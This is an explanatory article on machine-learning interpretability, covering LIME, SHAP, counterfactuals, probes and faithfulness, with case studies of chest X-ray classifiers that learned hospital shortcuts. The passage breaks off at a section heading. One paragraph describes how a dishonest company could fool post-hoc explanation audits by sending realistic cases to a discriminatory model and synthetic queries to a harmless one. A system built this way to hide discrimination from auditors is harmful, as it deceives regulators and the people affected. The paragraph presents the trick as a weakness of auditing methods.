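# How understanding a model helps with debugging, finding bias, giving people recourse and vetting before deployment

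## What it means to understand a model, and four uses for it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a patient's record, into a prediction. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples they kept out of training. High accuracy shows that the predictions are mostly right on similar data, but not what they depend on. Understanding a model means knowing what its predictions depend on well enough to act on it.

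A model can score well for reasons that make it useless. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using posts from internet discussion groups. It correctly classified 94% of the posts they had held back for testing. When they looked at which words drove individual predictions, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

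### The four uses

People want to understand models for four main purposes: to find errors (debugging), to detect discrimination, to tell people who were refused what they could change, and to decide before deployment whether a model is fit for its intended use (vetting). Lakkaraju gives an invented example of each in *Explainable Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard teaching slides.

In the debugging example, a model labels a photograph "Siberian husky", and an engineer discovers that the prediction relies on the wrong features of the picture and sets out to fix the model. The example goes back to an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues with a classifier that had in effect learned to detect snow. Snow is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

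Understanding a model can help people find bias. For example, someone examining a model that rates a defendant as risky to release on bail might find that race and gender contributed to the rating. Real cases are often less direct, because a model that never receives a person's race can still use it indirectly through a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, as postcode can for ethnicity.

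In Lakkaraju's third example, a model turns down a loan applicant. The applicant learns that they would be approved if their salary were 50,000 higher and they paid their credit card bills on time for three months. Recourse is a change like this, which a person can actually make and which would turn a refusal into an approval.

The slides illustrate vetting with a model that sorts patients into sick and healthy. It predicts that a man is sick if he has a cold and a cough, but its prediction for a woman depends on whether her patient ID number is above 200. A regulator who sees that rule refuses to approve the model. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a real dataset with a similar problem, in which the patient ID correlated heavily with the answer in both the training and validation data.

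The same patient model illustrates a fifth use on Lakkaraju's list, deciding when to trust a prediction. A doctor who knows about the ID rule can disregard the model's output for women. The regulator uses the same knowledge, but at a different time.

People want to understand a model for different reasons. Engineers and researchers want to debug it. Auditors and regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Commission, want to detect bias and vet the model. Decision makers such as doctors and judges want to know when to rely on a prediction, and affected people want recourse. Lakkaraju counts loan applicants as "end users", but *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) reserves that term for the person who applies the model, such as a loan officer, and calls the people affected by its decisions "imposed users". An imposed user mainly wants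 to challenge a decision or find out how to get a better one next time, and a tool that serves the loan officer well may not help with either.

### Glass-box models

The most direct way to understand a model is to build one simple enough in form for people to read, called a glass-box model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that its decision logic must be explicit by design and no more complex than humans can handle.

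An imaginary lender can serve as an example. It gives every applicant a score and approves those who reach zero or more:

Score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.6 × late payments + 0.1 × years of credit history − 3

Anyone can see what matters to this lender. A late payment lowers the score by 0.6 points, as much as losing 12,000 of annual income. Each year of credit history adds 0.1 points, as much as an extra 2,000 of income. An applicant with an income of 40,000, two late payments and nine years of history scores 2 − 1.2 + 0.9 − 3 = −1.3, and the lender refuses the loan.

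A model with a simple form can still be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a formula like this one when hundreds of inputs contribute to it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) go further and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which language models give more weight to some words than to others. Some researchers had assumed that the attention weights explained the model's reasoning, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

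Lakkaraju advises using a glass-box model wherever one is accurate enough for the job. Sometimes none is, although more flexible kinds, such as additive models that fit a separate curve for each input, come closer. Other times an organisation lacks the data to train its own model, or has bought a proprietary one whose workings the vendor keeps secret. People then have to explain a model that already exists.

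### Post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation describes a model's behaviour using a separate method, applied after the model is trained. The most common kind is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to one prediction. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to send it inputs and see what comes back. Suppose the question is why a model sees a Labrador in a photograph. LIME works in five steps:

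1. It makes many altered copies of the photograph, each with some patches greyed out.
2. It runs the copies through the model and records the predictions.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple linear model to these weighted results.
5. It presents the patches with the largest weights in the linear model as the explanation.

*Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, by Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh, gives an example in which a model assigns a Labrador a probability of 0.21 in the original picture, and 0.92, 0.001 and 0.34 in three copies with some patches greyed out. LIME fits the linear model to predict these probabilities from which patches are present. For text, LIME deletes words instead, which is how it revealed the classifier's reliance on the word "Posting".

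Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the original model, π measures closeness to the case in question, L measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The formula leaves several choices open, such as how to alter the input and how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and different choices can give different explanations. Explanations can also vary by chance, because LIME picks its alterations at random. Lakkaraju reports that repeated runs on the same case produce different results.

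*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this case among the inputs. For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant to the toy lender has an income of 50,000, one late payment and ten years of history, the refused applicant's attributions are as follows.

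| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Years of credit history | 9 | 10 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Score, and sum of attributions | −1.3 | −0.1 | | −1.2 |

The attributions add up to −1.2, the change from −0.1 to −1.3. Late payments lowered the model's output the most, and the credit history hardly lowered it.

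Such a table is easy to misread as advice, because attributions measure distance from the average, while the lender's decision depends on whether the score is above zero. The average applicant scores −0.1 and would also be refused. The refused applicant could therefore undo all three disadvantages, reach the average on every input, and still not get the loan.

An attribution also differs from a sensitivity, which is the change in the output when an input changes by one unit. The toy lender's sensitivity to income is 0.05 per thousand for everyone, but the attribution for income is −0.5 for this applicant, zero for someone with an income of 50,000, and +0.5 for someone with 60,000.

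Most models are not linear, so one input's contribution depends on the others. If the lender took off a further 0.4 points when an applicant had both an income under 45,000 and more than one late payment, the refused applicant would score −1.7. We can explain this score by starting from the average applicant and switching to the real values one at a time. If income is switched first, it accounts for −0.5, and the late payments then account for −1.0 because they trigger the penalty. In the opposite order, the late payments account for −0.6 and income for −0.9. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives −0.7 for income and −0.8 for late payments, so the penalty is split equally between them. Adding the −0.1 for credit history gives −1.6, which is again the whole gap between this applicant's score and the average applicant's.

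This rule for dividing credit comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among players. For a model with M inputs, the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the prediction that one would expect knowing only the inputs in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scheme has three properties together. The attributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get no credit, and an input whose contribution grows from one model to another must never lose credit for it. The price is computation. The number of sets doubles with every additional input, so in practice software approximates the values.

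On images, developers draw feature attributions as a heatmap, or saliency map, in which bright areas mark the pixels that mattered most. Many heatmap methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Influence functions, a less common type of post-hoc explanation, estimate which training examples most affected a given prediction.

### Counterfactual explanations

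A counterfactual explanation states which inputs would have had to change, and by how much, for the decision to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it with refused applicants in mind. In their example, a bank tells a customer that it refused a loan because the customer's income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision, or in their terms the "closest possible world" with a different outcome. For the toy lender, if only income may vary, the smallest change is an increase from 40,000 to 66,000.

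Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better one. None of these requires explaining the model's internal logic, which may involve millions of variables and which companies have reasons to keep secret. A counterfactual is also easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered application and see whether the decision changes.

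A decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the definition does not identify which of them a person can use. For example, it may be accurate that the bank would have approved a younger applicant, but that offers no recourse. The definition also leaves open how to measure the size of a change, since there is no natural way to weigh a late payment against a year of credit history.

### Reading activations

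Neural networks, the models behind image classifiers and chatbots, compute their output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who has the network itself can see these numbers, and researchers have several ways of interpreting them.

One approach tests for a concept that researchers choose in advance. In Lakkaraju's example, they want to know how much a network relies on stripes to recognise a zebra. They run a set of striped images and a set of random images through the network and record the activations. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations, and take the direction at right angles to the dividing boundary as the network's representation of stripes. Finally, they calculate how much the zebra prediction changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. A simple classifier that reads information out of activations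 like this is called a probe.

Researchers use other methods to look for concepts that nobody specified beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to rewrite the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. They then work out what each feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. Mechanistic interpretability is the wider effort to work out the steps of a network's computation, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer software without its source code.

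These methods are attractive because they deal with the computation itself. But Moshkovitz and colleagues object that the field has no precise definition of a "concept", and they point to experiments in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler techniques at steering a model's behaviour.

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation explains one prediction, and a global explanation explains the whole model's behaviour. The toy lender's formula is a global explanation. The table of attributions is local, and another applicant would have a different one. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against inferring one kind of explanation from the other, because an input that matters a great deal overall may be irrelevant in a given case, and vice versa.

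Whether a person needs local or global understanding depends on the use. Recourse requires local understanding, since the applicant cares about one decision. Vetting requires global understanding, because a regulator who examined only male patients would never see the rule about ID numbers. Debugging tends to use both, starting with a single strange prediction and ending with a claim about the whole model.

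LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are designed to give local explanations, and people have tried to build global ones from them. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure that selects a small, varied and representative set of cases for a person to inspect along with their explanations. In distillation, a developer instead trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce the complex model's predictions across the whole dataset, and then reads the simple model. How much this reveals about the complex model depends on how closely the simple one matches it.

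### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that the literature had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. If the toy lender told the refused applicant that the problem was a short credit history, the applicant might well believe it, even though credit history accounts for only −0.1 of the −1.2.

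Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. If they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so they end up judging its plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no bearing on what the model did.

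Davis and colleagues nevertheless recommend measuring usefulness by giving one group the model and another the model plus the explanation, then comparing how well they do a task. The two positions are compatible as long as it is clear what the explanation is for. A doctor who only wants to know when to rely on a prediction could accept the punctuation trick, but it would be worthless to an engineer looking for the fault or an auditor asking whether race played a part.

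Faithfulness has to be tested separately. In an erasure test, researchers delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes, as it should. Another test replaces a network's learned parameters with random ones, which should change the explanation completely. Lakkaraju's slides show heatmap methods that fail this test because their heatmaps look much the same before and after. No method passes every test in every case, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

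Deliberate deception is a separate problem. LIME and the common versions of SHAP query a model with altered inputs, many of which look like no real applicant. Lakkaraju describes how a dishonest company could exploit this by building a system that first checks whether a case looks real. The system sends realistic cases to a model that decides by race and odd-looking ones to a harmless model. An auditor who uses LIME mostly gets answers from the harmless model, so the explanation doesn't show that the system decides real cases by race.

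### Who uses explanations in practice

The first substantial evidence on how companies use these methods came from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually as Shapley values. Engineers were the most common audience, and they used the explanations to debug models and check them before release. The paper describes eight deployments in some detail. In five the explanations went to engineers, in three to specialists such as loan officers, and in none to the people the decisions affected. Nobody reported deploying a global method.

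Engineers at a company building software to read drivers' faces checked heatmaps to see which parts of the image their models used. They found that a detector for raised cheeks was using the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. This is much like the debugging that the husky slide illustrates. The engineers could inspect the heatmaps for one video, but they had no sensible way to average them over 100 million frames, so the method did not scale.

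Companies had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. The explanations often conflicted with expert judgement, partly because the models had picked up spurious correlations. Some took too long to compute, and some risked leaking private data. An insurer hoped to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the method kept returning the same few outliers for everyone.

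More recent interviews suggest that the tools have changed less since around 2020 than the reasons for using them. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen people who work with language models, ten of them in industry. SHAP and LIME were still the most popular methods. Most interviewees wanted explanations mainly to justify predictions to users, clients or regulators, and debugging was the other common reason. Eleven found their methods insufficient. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, an interview study with fourteen practitioners at eleven companies, found that practitioners used SHAP and LIME to understand the model but gave other stakeholders tailored explanations.

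These samples are small, but a much wider review has similar findings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle fairness, transparency and related concerns. It concludes that companies have adopted toolkits and guidelines more widely, but that these still fit poorly with particular products and day-to-day work.

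Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 users of post-hoc explanation methods for their 2026 paper. Of these, 62% named machine-learning specialists among the intended audience, 50% named experts in other fields and 29% named non-experts. About 71% of the respondents were academics, so the survey is weak evidence of what a bank shows its applicants, but better evidence of how carefully specialists check their own tools. Three quarters said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had either never tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

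## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Engineers use explanations most often for debugging, and this worked for chest X-ray classifiers. In 2020, many research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on X-rays with high accuracy. Two doctoral students at the University of Washington and their supervisor suspected that the networks were recognising something other than the disease. They had reason to, because a study of pneumonia had found a similar fault two years earlier.

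### The hospital as a clue to pneumonia

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on held-back images from the two training hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

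The score of 0.931 was odd because the same network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Combining the two sets made the task easier because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where it appeared in 34.2% of images, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without. Someone who ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, would have scored 0.861.

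A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. It divided each image into a grid of 49 regions, and in an NIH image, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

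Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers had to look through the images by hand to realise that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted.

A network that can recognise the hospital may not use that information when diagnosing pneumonia. To test this, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

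| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from familiar hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets.

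### COVID-19 data with a separate source for each answer

The COVID-19 networks had an even stronger clue. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that many groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset the same way. The positives came from a public collection of 408 images, compiled from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negatives from the NIH's collection of 112,120 images.

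The researchers call this near worst-case confounding. Any consistent difference between the two collections of images, such as lettering or cropping, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A network could get every training image right by learning to recognise which collection it came from.

The team could not simply download the published models. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that research groups usually share instructions for building a model instead of the trained model. The team therefore designed a representative network, varied it in small ways and audited hundreds of versions.

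The researchers tested the networks on held-back images from the original sources and on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks did very well on the first set but lost half of their performance on the second. The researchers expected networks trained on the Valencian data to do better, because one research group had published both the positive and the negative images. But these networks also did well on images from their own source and badly on others. The positive and negative images still came from separate collections, which covered different periods and different sets of hospitals.

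DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when the team counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This test addressed the possibility that images from scientific papers showed unusually clear disease, while many Valencian patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs.

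Before anyone looked at an explanation, the external test had therefore shown that the networks were unreliable in new hospitals and probably used shortcuts, but it hadn't revealed what the shortcuts were.

### From heatmaps to edited images

The team began with heatmaps, using a method called Expected Gradients. It compares the X-ray x with a randomly chosen COVID-negative training image x′. It blends the two in a random proportion α, measures how sensitive the model's output f is to each pixel of the blend, and multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the two images at that pixel. The attribution of pixel i is the average over many such draws:

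φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the left and right markers, which differed between the two collections, or arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. Others highlighted the corners and edges of the image, the outline of the heart, or the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

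A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but someone still has to work out why they matter. A highlighted diaphragm might reflect how the patient was standing, or whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front. The team interpreted it this way, but the heatmap alone could not confirm it.

The team used generated images to see more clearly how the COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays differed. They trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and another to do the reverse. They penalised the networks when converting an image and then converting it back didn't restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. To make an image look positive, the first network clouded the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

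These images resemble counterfactual explanations, but the generators had learned from the two collections and not from the classifiers, so their changes showed what a classifier could use. To check what the classifiers did use, the team gave them the altered images, and their predictions reliably switched. This confirmed that the alterations included most of what the classifiers relied on. The test did not show how much the lungs and the markers each contributed, because the generator could change both in the same image.

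The team edited X-rays by hand to test how much features other than the disease affected the classifier's output. In one pair, they swapped only the markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied its odds by about 700.

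The edits are the strongest evidence in the study because they show how changing one thing affected the diagnosis. Making them doesn't require an explanation method, but someone has to know what to edit, and the heatmaps and generated images provided candidates.

Looking for specific shortcuts also revealed a weakness in external testing. Some shortcuts work across hospitals, so they raise a model's score on outside data as well. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. Differences in patient positioning also carried over. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from recognising COVID-19. That estimate is rough, because they measured the half of the performance that was lost in new hospitals but not how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

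Chest drains are a clearer example of a shortcut that carries over between hospitals. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains identifies patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that one network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Testing at another hospital might not expose this, because doctors there use drains too.

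The COVID-19 audit produced a warning rather than a repair to a working product. DeGrave said in an article by the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had deployed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. His co-author Janizek added that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many. The team had also suspected shortcuts from the start, so the audit doesn't show whether explanations help people who have no such suspicion. Experiments with planted shortcuts and trials with doctors test that.

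### Why removing one shortcut can leave others

DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that their main recommendation was to collect better data, with every hospital contributing both positive and negative cases. They found that changing the data made far more difference than changing the network's design.

Statistical corrections work poorly when all the images from each source share the same label. One popular correction trains a network to ignore whatever distinguishes the sources. But if all the infected patients come from one source, the signs of infection also distinguish the sources, so the network would have to ignore those too.

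Cropping each image to the lungs removes the markers and borders but leaves any clues inside the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which a network analysed only the lung area. The network's heatmaps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but the researchers still found signs of bias from the source of the images.

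Sharpness and contrast are clues of this kind, since they affect the whole picture. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks called shortcut detectives to look for such clues. If a detective for sharpness can separate the COVID-positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, sharpness is a potential shortcut there. The detectives found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts for which no one has built a detective.

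A developer can also retrain a model on edited images. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar did this with everyday photographs in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021). Their model found 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. When they removed the people from pictures that had both a person and a racket, the model's answer changed 63% of the time. A heatmap for one of these pictures would have misled them, because it made the model appear not to rely on the person.

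Plumb and colleagues covered the people with grey boxes and added those pictures to the training data. They also removed rackets, so that half of the edited pictures contained a racket and half did not. Otherwise, every picture with a grey box would have contained a racket, and the model could have learned that grey boxes mean rackets. The retrained model depended less on people and performed better on unfamiliar datasets. The method needs an outline of every relevant object, which is feasible for a marker on an X-ray but not for a difference in contrast.

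Training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the answer, so a model that can no longer use one shortcut may rely on the next most useful one. Researchers at Dartmouth Health saw this in models that appeared to tell from knee X-rays whether a person drank beer. The models relied on cues such as the X-ray equipment and the markers of particular clinical sites. The researchers had little success eliminating these influences, because the models learned other hidden patterns.

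Some of these patterns are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) follows earlier work by the same team, which found that models for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans used such patterns as cues to the patient's sex and race. The team found this by comparing heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for sex and race.

### Checking the data before training

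*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed the tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026), Unberath, one of the researchers, gives the example of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth, and the two clinics use different cameras. A model trained on these photographs may associate rulers and camera quality with cancer, then fail on a smartphone picture taken at home.

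G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, on utility and detectability. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer, and detectability measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or text. A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if it can detect the attribute and the attribute helps predict the answer.

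Drenkow and colleagues applied it to a public collection of 25,331 skin images. The year and the original height and width of the image had the highest combined scores, probably because they reflect the camera or clinic. Image height had a utility of 0.050 and a detectability of 0.887, even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Age had a utility of 0.035 but was hard to detect, at 0.112. Skin colour was easier to detect, at 0.424, but had zero utility. By adding artificial attributes of known strength, the researchers estimated that a model relying on the worst of these shortcuts could lose about 0.2 AUC where the shortcut no longer worked.

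An audit of this kind could have flagged the COVID-19 datasets if someone had recorded the source of each image. Records of other shortcuts are often missing. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, does not record which patients had drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore relied on a separate network trained to find the drains, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. A high G-AUDIT score means that a model could use an attribute, but someone still has to check whether a particular model does.

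### Newer models and newer tests of heatmaps

Large general-purpose models can use similar shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined how a model that handles both text and images sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the main concepts the model used was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Like a chest drain, these indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

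In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the parts of a network that respond to a shortcut. They studied a type of network that divides a picture into patches and uses components called attention heads to give some patches more weight than others. One of the 144 heads focused on the corner where hospitals stamp text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs in those images rose by about half. Retraining the whole network on X-rays did not stop the head from focusing on the corner.

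Switching off this head in a network trained for diagnosis changed 5% of the predictions, and did so about equally often whether or not the head had focused on the corner. Switching off two more heads didn't change that comparison. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information in many places and that tests of its output cannot detect the problem. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the head attends to the text but the diagnosis hardly depends on it. Painting over the corner showed what the head responded to, whereas DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps measured the effect on the diagnosis.

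Some developers go further than DeGrave and colleagues and display a heatmap beside each prediction, expecting a doctor to notice when the model relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can reveal such errors. They trained two networks on the NIH images and applied them to X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities that the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

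For each prediction, the researchers calculated how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. They then tried to detect errors from the model's confidence, with and without this score. Adding the score never improved the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, heatmaps concentrated on the chest accompanied slightly more errors at the NIH after allowing for confidence, but fewer in Hanoi.

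In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. A doctor looking at a heatmap might notice details that a single score leaves out, such as a bright spot on a marker. But a heatmap centred on the lungs is only weak evidence that the network is detecting disease, because the lung area of an X-ray can also carry traces of the scanner.

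## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice a faulty model

The researchers who audited the COVID-19 networks suspected shortcuts from the start. A flaw counts as known here if someone already suspects a particular shortcut, such as a hospital's marker, and wants to check whether the model uses it. An engineer who receives a finished model may not suspect anything, in which case a shortcut is an unknown flaw and she has to notice for herself that something is wrong.

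An explanation could help people check whether a suspected flaw in a model is real without helping them notice a flaw they don't already suspect. Researchers can test this by deliberately building a flaw into a model, showing the model to people with and without explanations, and seeing who objects. Three experiments of this kind appear to have conflicting results.

### Huskies on snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

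The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier was right on eight, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then showed the same photographs with LIME explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

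| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped, but the students already had evidence that the model relied on snow. Both errors suggested it, and 12 students had listed snow among their guesses before seeing the explanations. About half of the pictures contained snow, so it appeared repeatedly in the explanations. Hearing the same questions again may also have made some students more suspicious, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered them twice without seeing explanations.

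Ribeiro and colleagues ran two other tests with people who were not machine-learning experts, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one, participants compared two versions of the classifier for messages about Christianity and atheism. The original relied on words like "Posting", and the researchers had removed many such words by hand for the edited version. The original scored higher on held-back posts (94.0% against 88.6%), so a developer who relied on test accuracy would have chosen it, but it scored lower on web pages from outside the collection (57.3% against 69.0%). Most participants picked the edited version after seeing explanations of at most six words each for a handful of posts.

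In the other test, participants marked words in the explanations that they thought the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the outside web pages.

Nobody had told these participants what the flaw was. The explanations are probably why they noticed it, because in an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection of posts and did not notice the problem. But the participants had reason to suspect that something was wrong, since they were asked to choose the better of two classifiers or to delete words. They also needed no expertise to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

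### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

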